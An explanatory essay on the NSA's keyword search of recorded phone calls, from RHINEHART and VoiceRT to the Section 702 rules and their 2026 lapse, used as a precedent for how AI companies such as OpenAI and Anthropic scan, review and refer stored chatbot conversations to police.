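# Rules for searching stored conversations: the NSA's keyword search of recordings as a precedent for AI chat archives

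## Recorded calls, AI conversations and the question of who may search them

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States. Since at least 2006, its analysts have been able to type a word and find recorded phone calls in which somebody spoke it. Most of the public rules on searching stored communications came later. They cover who may search, for what reason, what record is kept of the search and how long the material is stored. Companies that run AI systems now also store conversations, including both what people type to a chatbot and what it answers. The intelligence agencies' rules are an obvious place to look for a model because there is a long public record of their successes and failures.

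The NSA's keyword search tool is older than most of the published rules, and those rules cover only part of what the agency holds. An official who calls such a search lawful may mean that a court approved the procedures behind it, or only that the agency followed instructions the executive branch wrote for itself.

### Collecting and searching

Signals intelligence is information drawn from the electronic systems that foreign targets use, such as communications networks, radars and weapons. The NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* describes the agency's mission as limited to information about international terrorists and foreign powers, organizations or persons. This section focuses on phone calls and emails.

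An agency collects a communication when it acquires a copy. It searches, or in official terms runs a query, when it uses one or more terms to retrieve communications from an existing store. The search can be about different people than the collection was, so it is not merely a consequence of the collection, even though the agency already has the material.

Suppose the NSA records the calls of a shipping agent in Karachi whom it suspects of moving weapons parts, and one of his callers is a cousin in Ohio. If an analyst searches the database for the cousin's phone number six months later, that is a separate decision about the cousin, and the grounds for recording the shipping agent don't justify it.

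The delay between recording and searching also matters. *For Media Mining the Future Is Now* (Picone, 2018), an internal NSA newsletter article from August 2006 that became public in January 2018, described analysts searching repeatedly through months of past traffic. When new information turned up, they went back to look for what everyone had missed. This is a sensible way to do intelligence work, but it also means that analysts can search a stored call for things nobody had thought of when the agency recorded it.

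### Section 702 and the court that approves it

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that the executive branch had long spied on domestic groups for their political views. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which hears the government's applications mostly in secret and without an opposing party. Under FISA's original rules, the government must show probable cause for each target that the person or body is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the phone line or account to be monitored.

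Section 702 departed from that design for historical reasons set out in the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration collected communications in bulk outside FISA. After the practice became public in 2005, the administration sought the FISC's approval for it. In January 2007 the court let the government judge whether one party to a call had terrorist ties, but in May it went back to making that judgment itself for each target. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress responded with a temporary law in August 2007 and with Section 702 in July 2008.

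Under Section 702, the FISC approves a surveillance program for up to a year, and the agencies choose individual targets without returning to the court. To get this approval, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification containing the procedures for choosing targets, limiting what happens to information about Americans (minimization) and searching the results. Once the court approves, the agencies can direct phone and internet companies to help. Targets must be foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The agencies may not target US persons, a term that covers citizens, permanent residents, and US companies and associations.

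The government gets the material in two ways. Under PRISM, it obtains a target's communications from the companies that provide the service. Under Upstream, telecommunications companies take them from the main cables of the US internet and phone network.

Americans' conversations still end up in the store when they talk to foreigners abroad whom the agency is targeting. This is called incidental collection because the Americans aren't the targets, however many of their conversations the agency captures. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog agency, warned in its first study of the program that it "gains access to numerous personal conversations of U.S. persons", as quoted by The Intercept (2015), a news site that has published many of the documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The public doesn't know how many, and the Congressional Research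 Service lists the missing figures among the complaints that Congress heard before it renewed the law in 2024.

The program's defenders answer that this is far from spying on Americans. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report, stresses that incidental collection differs "in scope and kind" from targeting somebody, and repeats the board's earlier conclusion that the program would be a poor tool for watching American dissidents. This argument is persuasive about collection, since the NSA gets only the calls and messages that touch a foreign target, but less so about searching. An analyst who searches the stored data for an American's name gets everything that mentions it, regardless of which target led to its collection. The same report concedes that many of the violations before 2023 were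 improper searches by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) of data that the government had lawfully collected.

### Executive Order 12333

The NSA traces its power to collect communications mainly to Executive Order 12333, a presidential instruction from 1981, and to a lesser extent to FISA. The agency uses the order mainly to collect foreigners' communications that take place wholly outside the United States, according to the NSA's *Executive Order 12333*. It may also capture a call from somebody abroad to somebody in Chicago. Most of this collection happens outside the country, beyond the reach of FISA, so the FISC does not review it.

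The NSA conducts most of its signals intelligence solely under the executive order. Its *Legal Fact Sheet* (2013) states that "FISA only regulates a subset" of this work.

This larger part also has rules. *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex* (2021), a legal analysis, explains several layers of them, including a Defense Department annex on signals intelligence and a standing NSA directive known as USSID-18. On June 29, 2023, the NSA added a binding internal policy to carry out a newer presidential order on safeguards for signals intelligence (NSA, 2023). The difference is that the executive branch writes these rules, and a president can amend the older order without Congress, as George W. Bush did extensively in 2008. No court has to approve the result each year. Some of the detailed operating rules are probably also classified, so outsiders can't check whether the agency follows them.

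### The order of events

In 2004, the NSA gave its analysts a prototype for searching speech. By August 2006, Picone wrote, it was in use "throughout the NSA/CSS Enterprise", meaning the agency and the military code-breaking services attached to it. But he also wrote that just over two hundred analysts had access to any of the new tools for mining audio, images and text.

Section 702 did not exist until Congress enacted it in July 2008, and for its first decade it contained few rules about searches. When Congress renewed the law in January 2018, it required the agencies to adopt court-approved querying procedures and record every US-person search term they used. In April 2024 Congress tightened the rules for the FBI, whose staff now usually need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before they search for information about an American.

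The tool had been in use across the agency for more than eleven years before a statute first required a record of what analysts searched for, and that requirement applied only to Section 702 data.

That limit may matter a great deal for the precedent, because nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA has used speech search on Section 702 data. The Intercept looked for an answer in the Snowden documents. Every specific example it found appeared to involve calls intercepted abroad, which fall under Executive Order 12333. The documents did not show whether the agency also used the technology on Section 702 recordings, although no technical obstacle prevented it.

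Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, would not settle the matter. He told a Washington audience in May 2015 that the agency had many technical capabilities and used them all lawfully. Asked whether anyone had told the FISC about speech recognition, he replied that the court's orders define what processing the agency may do, and that it makes no difference whether a computer or "800 monkeys sitting at typewriters" does the transcribing.

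Litt's argument has some merit. A rule tied to one technology goes out of date with it, and a good reason for a search should be a good reason whatever technology is used. But his argument holds only if the orders address processing, and The Intercept found no published order that appeared to address it specifically. His monkey comparison also leaves out scale. No agency could hire enough people to listen to every international call, and that limit used to protect callers without a written rule. Software that turns speech into searchable text removes the limit, so permission to record, given when most recordings would go unheard, now allows more than it did.

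The NSA precedent therefore combines a search method with a set of rules that may never have governed it. The keyword search of recorded calls is documented mainly for collection abroad, while the most detailed public rules on searching are those for Section 702.

### Repeal in June 2026 and the fight over renewal

Section 702 is no longer law. Congress gave it an expiry date in 2008 and set a new one at each renewal, and the 2024 renewal set April 20, 2026. That spring, House Speaker Mike Johnson could not keep his party united, and Republican defections defeated both a five-year extension and an eighteen-month one. Congress then passed a ten-day extension (Michigan Public, 2026).

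On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. According to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), the bill would have increased the criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to provide written statements for searches related to Americans. The bill stalled, and a day later Congress settled for a second stopgap, which moved the repeal date to June 12.

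Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has long pressed for a warrant requirement. According to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), he agreed to the 45-day stopgap only after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee committed to a letter about a classified FISC opinion dated March 17, 2026. The letter asked the government to publish the opinion within fifteen days. As of June 22, the opinion did not appear to be public.

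President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats opposed any extension (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026). A procedural vote in the Senate failed on June 5, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, and the law expired a week later.

Very little stopped, because a transition clause keeps every order and directive in force until its own expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the FISC approved a year of surveillance in March. Companies that receive directives keep their legal protection, and the court can still hold them in contempt if they refuse to comply. The FISC set a precedent in 2008, when it ruled that directives issued under the temporary law of 2007 remained in force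 after that law expired. The agencies can therefore keep collecting, and keep searching under the approved procedures, until March 17, 2027.

After that date, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, as it did before 2007. It might try to avoid this through an executive order. On June 6 the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft one, if necessary, to fill the gap. Some collection that a court now reviews each year could then move to rules that the president alone controls. In that case, the repeal would have weakened the safeguards it was supposed to make public.

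The oversight board's staff found that 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 drew on Section 702 information from the NSA. Supporters want to renew the law in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the arrival of the new Congress in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, openly gave the reason, saying that if Congress waits until early next year, "it's going to be a very different 702". A coalition of advocacy groups has asked Congress to keep the renewal out of must-pass bills, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026).

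Wyden wants major reforms before Congress renews the surveillance powers. On November 20, he told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to getting those reforms. No report of a renewal had appeared by early December.

### AI interaction archives

An AI interaction archive is a stored record of people's prompts to an AI system, the system's replies, the files people upload and the associated account data. Its users include members of the public who use a chatbot and AI developers, meaning both the staff of AI companies and the outside programmers who build those companies' models into their own products. A developer's stored traffic can include unreleased code, test results and the words of the developer's own customers.

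The company that holds the archive can search it without asking an outsider for the data. Its employees or software may go through conversations to find misuse, trace a fault or learn what people use the product for.

The state usually starts the search. A police force or an intelligence agency may demand the records of a named account. It may also make a reverse prompt demand, which requires the company to find every user who typed a given prompt. The government has no suspect yet, and the company has to search everybody's conversations to find one.

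The third searcher is the opponent in a lawsuit. Someone who sues an AI company or one of its users can ask a judge to order the other side to hand over stored conversations as evidence. The people who wrote them may have nothing to do with the case and may never learn that lawyers have read them.

In one respect, an NSA analyst is closer to the company's own employee than to the state in this list, because both search a store that their employer already holds. The rules on querying exist for that situation, in which no outsider has to provide access to the data.

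## How the NSA made recorded speech searchable

An analyst can search emails by keyword as soon as they arrive because they are already text. A recorded phone call is only sound, so a computer can't find the word "detonator" in it by matching letters. For decades, someone who wanted to know what people had said in an intercepted call had to listen to it. Before the NSA could search calls by keyword, it needed software that converted the audio in advance into a form that could be matched against search terms.

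### From sound to a list of hits

*The SRI/OGI 2006 Spoken Term Detection System* (Vergyri, Shafran and colleagues, 2007) splits the search of recorded speech into two phases. The first runs once for each recording, before anyone searches it. Software converts each piece of audio, which the NSA calls a voice cut, into entries in an index. In the second phase, someone types a term, and the software looks it up in the index without going back to the audio. It returns a list of places where a speaker may have said the term, with the most likely first. The analyst then plays those recordings.

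The index can hold sounds or words. A phonetic index holds phones, the separate sounds of speech ("cat" has three). *A Phonetic Search Approach to the 2006 NIST Spoken Term Detection Evaluation* (Wallace, Vogt and Sridharan, 2007) describes one built at an Australian university. The system stores the most plausible sequences of phones in each recording, in runs of eleven, with alternatives where the sound is unclear. To search, it converts the term into phones with a pronunciation dictionary, and uses spelling rules to guess the phones of any word the dictionary lacks. It then looks for stored runs that match or nearly match the term.

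The program considers near-matches because the recognizer makes many mistakes. If the recognizer outputs phone *x* where the term requires phone *y*, the program adds a penalty of −log *p*(*y*|*x*), where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the speaker said *y* when the recognizer output *x*. The penalty is therefore smaller for sounds that the recognizer often confuses than for unlikely swaps. Runs with a low total penalty rank higher, after adjustments for how well the audio fits and how long the term is.

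Full speech-to-text goes further and guesses words, using a fixed vocabulary and statistics about which words tend to follow one another. Searching only the resulting transcript misses any word that the recognizer narrowly rejected. *Rapid and Accurate Spoken Term Detection* (Miller, Kleber and colleagues, 2007) describes a system, built at the Massachusetts company BBN Technologies, that also indexed the rejected guesses, each with an estimated probability. Including them made its searches much more accurate. Its English index held about eight times as many words as the best transcript, so most of the entries were words that nobody had said.

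Speech-to-text cannot find a word outside its vocabulary, which is a problem when people mostly search for rare words and names. A phonetic index has no such limit, and it is more practical for languages with few transcribed recordings. But short search terms produce many false hits. In Learning on Screen's *Intelligent speech*, testers who searched American news programs for "turnips" usually got "turn it" or "turn in". A phonetic index also provides no transcript to skim, so users have to listen to each hit to check it.

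### RHINEHART and NEXminer

Picone wrote in an August 1, 2006 article that the NSA's project began as an attempt to give its linguists a "Google for Voice". An office inside the agency developed the 2004 prototype, RHINEHART. The first generation of the technology centered on NEXminer, commercial software from the startup Nexidia. By 2006 analysts were using RHINEHART across many missions and languages.

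Picone suggested that analysts looking for bombs could search for "detonator" or "operation", a material such as "hydrogen peroxide", a place such as Baghdad, or the name of Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. "Hydrogen peroxide" is a better search term than "operation" because it is long and rare, and "operation" can also mean surgery. In the one success that Picone described, Persian linguists searched for "negotiations" or "America" and found a call in which an important Iranian target discussed the formation of the new Iraqi government, but he did not mention how many other calls contained the word "America".

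The software worked in two modes. In live matching, it compared incoming calls with word lists that analysts had set up beforehand and alerted them to matches almost at once. Retrospective searching was the repeated search of past traffic described earlier. A person starts each retrospective search by typing a word, and a supervisor could ask that person why they chose it. In live matching, someone writes a list once and the software applies it to every incoming call, including calls by people nobody had in mind.

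Live matching can also turn a search tool into a collection tool. In the NSA's *Dealing With a 'Tsunami' of Intercept* (2006), published internally four weeks after Picone's article, the language technology office reported that it was investigating how to scan all voice data for keywords before selecting calls by phone number. The agency would then pick out calls because of what people said in them, whereas an analyst normally has to name a phone first. By June 2011, according to a summary by the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ (2011), the US was testing keyword-based selection of voice calls in a system for regional intelligence in war zones, which stored everything its sensors picked up.

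### VoiceRT and its successor

VoiceRT was the voice component of RT-10, a program to shorten the time between intercepting a call in Iraq and acting on it. According to the NSA's *RT10 Overview* slides (2006), VoiceRT would build a phonetic index of one million voice cuts a day and compare incoming cuts with 1,000 stored voiceprints to identify known speakers. The agency planned to have it running in Baghdad by September 2006.

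One million a day was a design figure, and the NSA seems to have fallen well short of its plans. The secret budget request for fiscal year 2013, part of the National Intelligence Program's *Black Budget* (2015), lists targets and results for the number of voice files the agency made searchable by text. For 2008 the target was 1,000,000 and the result was 255,000. The result stayed below 290,000 in each of the next three years, although the agency had cut its targets to between 300,000 and 500,000. The budget page gives no unit of time, so these may not be daily figures. According to The Intercept, one analyst complained in 2006 that the new voice tools kept crashing and compared their initial speed to "molasses in January in Juneau".

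The tools improved. British officials who visited in the fall of 2007 saw that VoiceRT offered both phonetic search and speech-to-text, and by 2010 it could process more than 25 foreign languages. In September 2010, analysts in Mexico City found a conversation about a bomb threat by searching their intercepts for "bomba".

In the NSA's *Finding Nuggets — Quickly — in a Heap of Voice Collection* (May 2011), a technical director at the agency's Texas site credited speech-to-text search and related tools with helping to find smuggling tunnels in Tijuana and provide information about the shooting of US customs officials in Mexico. He had also traveled around Afghanistan to promote the technology, and expected it to take many months to work as well there as it did in Spanish. He admitted that veteran linguists were "not an easy sell".

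The gap was mostly due to a lack of training data. The NSA's *How Is Human Language Technology (HLT) Progressing?* (2011), a memo from that September, describes Spanish as the agency's most mature language for speech-to-text. For Pashto and Farsi, the agency had few transcribed recordings, and noisy radio intercepts also degraded the results. The memo reports that a new user in Texas, the morning after being trained, found an overlooked call by a drug trafficker. Stories like this come from an internal newsletter whose writers wanted colleagues to adopt the tools. They are good evidence that keyword search sometimes worked, but they leave out how often it found nothing.

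By then the NSA was retiring the VoiceRT systems outside its Washington headquarters. It planned to have a more robust replacement running by fiscal year 2013, based on speech-to-text keyword search and "paired dialogue transcription". The September memo refers to the agency's voice analytics effort as SPIRITFIRE, which The Intercept concluded was apparently VoiceRT's successor.

### Measuring accuracy

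The public has no accuracy figures for RHINEHART or VoiceRT. The best substitute is an open test that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, began in 2006. It covered Arabic, English and Mandarin, according to NIST's *Spoken Term Detection Portal*. Each system indexed a set of recordings without knowing the search terms, then received around a thousand of them and had to report where speakers had said each one. NIST scored the answers by "actual term-weighted value" (ATWV):

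$$\text{ATWV} = \underset{s}{\text{mean}}\left(\frac{N_{\text{correct}}(s)}{N_{\text{true}}(s)} - \beta \cdot \frac{N_{\text{spurious}}(s)}{T - N_{\text{true}}(s)}\right)$$

For each search term *s*, *N*<sub>true</sub> is the number of times speakers said it, *N*<sub>correct</sub> is the number of those the system found, and *N*<sub>spurious</sub> is the number of false hits. *T* is the length of the audio in seconds, and β, which NIST set at 999.9, determines how heavily a false hit counts against the score. The mean covers only terms that occur at least once. A perfect system scores 1, a system that reports nothing scores 0, and one with enough false hits scores below zero.

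In three hours of audio (10,800 seconds), each false hit lowers a term's score by about 0.09, so eleven false hits cancel the credit for finding every real occurrence of the term. But if the term occurs only once, finding it adds a full point, so a system gains on average by reporting any candidate with more than about an 8.5% chance of being right. The measure therefore favors reporting uncertain matches for rare words. This suits somebody looking for a single important call, but it also means that a high-scoring system can return many wrong answers.

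BBN's system had the best results on phone calls in all three languages. Miller and colleagues reported these figures:

| Language | Hours of speech used for training | Words wrong in development tests | ATWV in NIST's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,300 | 14.9% | 0.833 |
| Mandarin | about 260 | 31.7% | 0.381 |
| Levantine Arabic | 57 | 43.3% | 0.347 |

Some of the gap between languages came from inconsistent spelling and word breaks in the transcripts that NIST used as the answer key, but much of it came from less accurate speech recognition. The languages that mattered most to the NSA in 2006 were closer to the bottom of this table than the top.

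Phonetic search did far worse. The system that Wallace and colleagues entered scored 0.23 on English news broadcasts and 0.09 on English phone calls, where its recognizer got 45% of the speech sounds wrong. The system was a university project, and a commercial product may have done better.

Phonetic search was attractive because it promised to need less computing at scale. BBN's most accurate English version used 43 hours of processor time for every hour of audio. Assuming an average voice cut of three minutes, a million cuts would contain 50,000 hours of speech, and indexing that many each day would take about 90,000 processors running continuously. A faster version needed 2.7 hours per hour of audio and still scored 0.761. Wallace and colleagues, citing a talk by J. Picone at NIST's workshop that December, say full speech-to-text may be too expensive for some large collections. Picone is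 very probably the man who had written the NSA article in August.

Intercepted calls are harder to transcribe than test recordings. *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009), by a working group of British intelligence agencies, reports tests of three commercial recognizers on intercepted calls, mostly by speakers with Northern Irish accents. The best was BBN's Byblos, which Miller and colleagues also used and which the NSA had been running for at least ten years. Before the British trained Byblos on their own material, it turned a caller's "great, OK, that's perfect" into "critical credit book books post post purple". Even after retuning, its word error rate was 60%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

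A transcript can be worth searching even when it is too inaccurate to read. GCHQ had used Byblos to detect phone numbers read out by Caribbean drug runners. Although the recognizer's overall error rate was above 100%, it found the numbers very reliably because it only had to detect a string of digits. GCHQ had trouble with other keywords, partly because analysts were reluctant to suggest any, as the working group noted.

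### A thousand false hits for eight real ones

Even a tool with a tiny error rate produces mostly false hits when almost none of the recordings matter. In a hypothetical set of one million recordings, 10 matter, and the tool finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It finds 8, misses 2, and wrongly flags about 1,000 others. An analyst who opens a flagged recording at random has a less than 1% chance of getting one of the 8.

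The tool still saves a lot of listening time. If each recording takes three minutes to hear, a linguist could listen to all the flagged ones in about 50 hours, while the full million would take 50,000 hours. A good ranking would save even more time by putting the real hits near the top.

One search can return a thousand false hits. Each takes the agency three minutes to check, but for the people recorded, it means that a government employee has listened to their private call because the software misheard a word or because the caller was describing a film with a detonator in it.

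### Which calls the tool could reach

The leaked documents reveal much more about the tool than about whose calls it searched. The Intercept examined four main ways the NSA obtained calls involving Americans or records of them. It could rule out only the bulk collection of domestic phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, because those records listed who had called whom and for how long but contained no audio.

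The other three produced recordings. PRISM collected internet calls from services such as Skype, and Upstream collected ordinary phone calls to or from foreign targets. Under Executive Order 12333, the NSA sometimes collected the voice communications of entire countries, which would include those of Americans who lived there, visited or phoned a relative there.

The examples of speech search that The Intercept found in 2015 all appeared to come from abroad, but it later reported one inside the United States. When President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad of Iran came to New York for the United Nations General Assembly in 2007, the NSA obtained legal authorization and targeted the phones of as many of the 143 Iranian delegates as it could. According to The Intercept, analysts ran keyword searches on this traffic to find email addresses and conversations about prominent people. The targets were foreign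 officials, but the searches could also have included the conversations of anybody in New York who spoke to them on those phones.

The NSA also used speech-to-text on American English. The British working group reported that the agency did this to monitor communications security, which means checking the government's own lines for careless talk about secrets. This shows that the NSA had trained software for American voices, but it is not evidence that the agency used that software on private calls.

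Officials would not give further details. Litt, the intelligence director's lawyer, told The Intercept, "I am not acknowledging that these techniques exist even," although the NSA's own classification guide listed the existence of its speech-to-text models as unclassified. An agency spokesperson did not answer specific questions about privacy protections for Americans' calls. The question of whether internet calls received the same legal protection as ordinary phone calls also went unanswered. David Medine, then chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, declined to discuss whether any program had speech recognition, which the board's public reports did not mention. He did tell The Intercept that, hypothetically, the capability would let the government process information from more calls.

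The NSA has a reasonable case for keeping secret which calls it searches, since a target who knew could switch to another phone. It is less clear what the government gained by refusing to admit that the technology existed.

### The shortage of linguists

The shortage of listeners that used to protect callers was a problem for the NSA. Thomas Drake, a former NSA official who had trained as a linguist, told The Intercept that "there weren't enough ears" during the push after September 11 to make use of all the recordings.

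Picone (2006) predicted in *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)* that a single analyst would soon be able to sort through millions of cuts a day, which would let the NSA increase its collection by "orders of magnitude" without straining its analysts further. His office wanted to index all incoming intercepts. It was developing a phonetic recognizer for more than 90 languages because commercial firms had no reason to cover most of them.

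The agency still needed linguists. The 2006 slides stress that VoiceRT "does not replace linguists", and five years later the technical director from Texas was still complaining that the NSA had too few to process everything it collected. But linguists now had to check only the hits, so their number no longer determined how many calls the agency could examine. The cost was modest by the standards of intelligence budgets. Research on speech and language tools received $34.0 million in 2012, according to the NSA's *Human Language Technology Research* (2015).

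Jennifer Granick, then civil liberties director at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, said that "the economics of surveillance have totally changed". Part of this change is that recordings nobody had time to hear, which used to be worth very little, are now useful. Once they are indexed, any analyst can find them by searching for the right word, so the agency has a reason to record more and to keep the recordings longer.

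Picone's office was already developing software that would not need keywords. It would use analysts' past choices of intercepts to predict which ones they would want next, much as Amazon recommends products. Picone asked his readers to imagine coming to work and finding the five intercepts most worth transcribing at the top of the queue.

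## Who searches AI conversations today, and how

An analyst using RHINEHART had to think of a word to search for. AI companies now look for dangerous users with methods closer to the keyword-free software Picone's office was developing. A program, often an AI model, scans conversations and flags some of them, and a person then opens those.

To improve their chatbots' answers, companies pay people other than safety staff to read conversations that no scan has flagged. They also use software that reports what large numbers of users talk about without showing staff the chats.

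### How a flagged conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company enforces its rules on ChatGPT and lists several kinds of automated tools. A classifier is a program trained on labeled examples to estimate whether a text belongs in some category, such as threats. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before answering, which makes it more likely to distinguish a real threat from a character's line in a screenplay. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files. A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, and of these tools it most resembles the word lists that NSA analysts set up for live matching.

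OpenAI writes that these tools work "at scale" but does not specify what share of conversations they cover. A scan that skipped many conversations would be of little use, so users should probably assume that theirs are scanned.

Suppose a man has complained to ChatGPT about his former boss for weeks, then types that the boss will be sorry on Friday. A classifier flags the message as a possible threat, and the system sends it to a trained reviewer. The reviewer looks at the message, the conversation around it and what OpenAI calls "any relevant patterns of behavior over time", so one sentence can lead the reviewer to read weeks of the man's earlier chats. If the reviewer decides that he is writing a song or venting, the review ends, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that he will be told about it.

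If he has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI closes his account and any others he has, and tries to stop him from opening new ones. If the reviewer sees signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the man has not specified a victim, a method and a date.

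A user can appeal a ban, but an appeal is much less useful against a referral to the police, because they already have his name by the time he learns of it.

OpenAI's language on referrals to the police has become firmer. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that in August 2025 the company disclosed, midway through a long post about mental health, that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who planned to harm others. OpenAI wrote then that it "may refer" an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police, but in the April 2026 document it "notifies" them. Many people were furious about the 2025 disclosure because they had not realized anybody was scanning their chats. Since then, much of the pressure has come from people who think OpenAI reports too little.

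OpenAI announced further measures on October 30, 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the user's account if this happens several times. Ending a chat is much milder than a ban, but the software does it without passing the case to a reviewer. OpenAI also uses behavior and other signals to estimate which users are under 18, and moves them to a restricted version of ChatGPT. Adults mistaken for teenagers have to confirm their age through an outside company.

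Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can't read the teenager's conversations, but since July 2026 they have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates that account over violence.

Staff can also start from a lead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts from Russia. The accounts were promoting a self-described expert community based in Israel, and OpenAI banned them. This kind of investigation is closer to an NSA analyst's retrospective search than a scan is, because the investigator starts with a suspicion.

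### An arrest in Florida

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, also combines classifiers with human review. Its policy is to give user information to the authorities only when valid legal process requires it, with an exception for emergencies in which somebody may die or suffer serious physical injury. (Government demands for chats are a separate matter with their own rules.)

An arrest in the autumn of 2026 appears to be an example of the exception. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly typed to Claude on September 26 that she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning the user mentioned getting a new gun and wrote of a "last chance". According to the arrest report, Anthropic's automated systems flagged the messages, which went to a human review team because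 of their severity, and the team reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and the authorities charged her with making a written threat of violence. The sheriff later told a local television station that she said she used AI like a "diary".

This account comes entirely from the police. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled the conversation, so the case is decent evidence that a company's scan can lead to an arrest, but weak evidence of how often that happens. The messages also seem to have been easy for software to detect. If the arrest report is accurate, they named a target and mentioned a weapon, so a keyword list from 2006 would probably have caught them too.

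The charge raises the harder question of whether typing something to a chatbot is a threat if the writer never meant anyone to read it. An angry entry in a paper diary reaches nobody, but Claude can pass users' words to a person, and many users may not think about that while they type.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people and wounded at least 25. Police identified the suspect as an 18-year-old who was found dead at the scene. OpenAI had banned the suspect from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

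O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then had to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not refer it to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports an internal debate about whether to call, and quotes the threshold at the time as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after it learned of the attack.

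Software picked this account out of hundreds of millions and people reviewed it, so a better classifier would not have helped. If there was a failure, it was in the rule the reviewers applied afterward.

The ban did not work well either. OpenAI has a system to catch people who return after losing an account for violence, but it missed this suspect. After the suspect's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account and passed it to the police. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, which found that the shooter had discussed mass violence with the chatbot for months. A ban can leave the company unable to monitor a user who is still dangerous, and that user may keep using the chatbot through another account.

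O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today, because it had made its criteria more flexible. Outside experts had begun helping with the revision "several months ago", which means before the attack. She does not mention anyone rechecking the accounts that reviewers had banned but not reported under the old criteria.

Because OpenAI stores old conversations, it could have applied its new rule to old accounts, much as NSA analysts searched old calls. This would have reopened the conversations of people whom reviewers had already judged not to be an imminent danger, and nearly all of them would presumably have gone on to hurt nobody. Even so, the search looks worthwhile in hindsight. Nobody can know whether the police would have acted on a report in time.

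### Over 200 referrals in three months

In its October 30 post, OpenAI wrote that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so that is about one referral for every 4.5 million users.

The company gave almost no other information to help interpret the number. According to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), OpenAI did not disclose which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with any earlier quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that the company did not report how many chats it had ended or how many accounts it had banned or paused.

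The most useful missing figure is the number of flags, because the published total of referrals is consistent with very different systems. If 200 referrals came from 300 serious flags, OpenAI would be reporting most of what worries its reviewers. If they came from 300,000, the reviewers would be dismissing nearly everything, either because the software is poor or because the threshold for referral is high.

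The more flags there are, the less carefully reviewers can read each one. If a scan wrongly flagged just one user in 10,000 each week, reviewers would have 90,000 innocent people to look at. At 100 cases a day, that is full-time work for 180 people. These figures are invented, but real reviewers do seem to be overstretched. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. The article opens with a woman who felt that she "read people's diaries for a living". The Florida sheriff's suspect reportedly thought of her own chats as a diary too.

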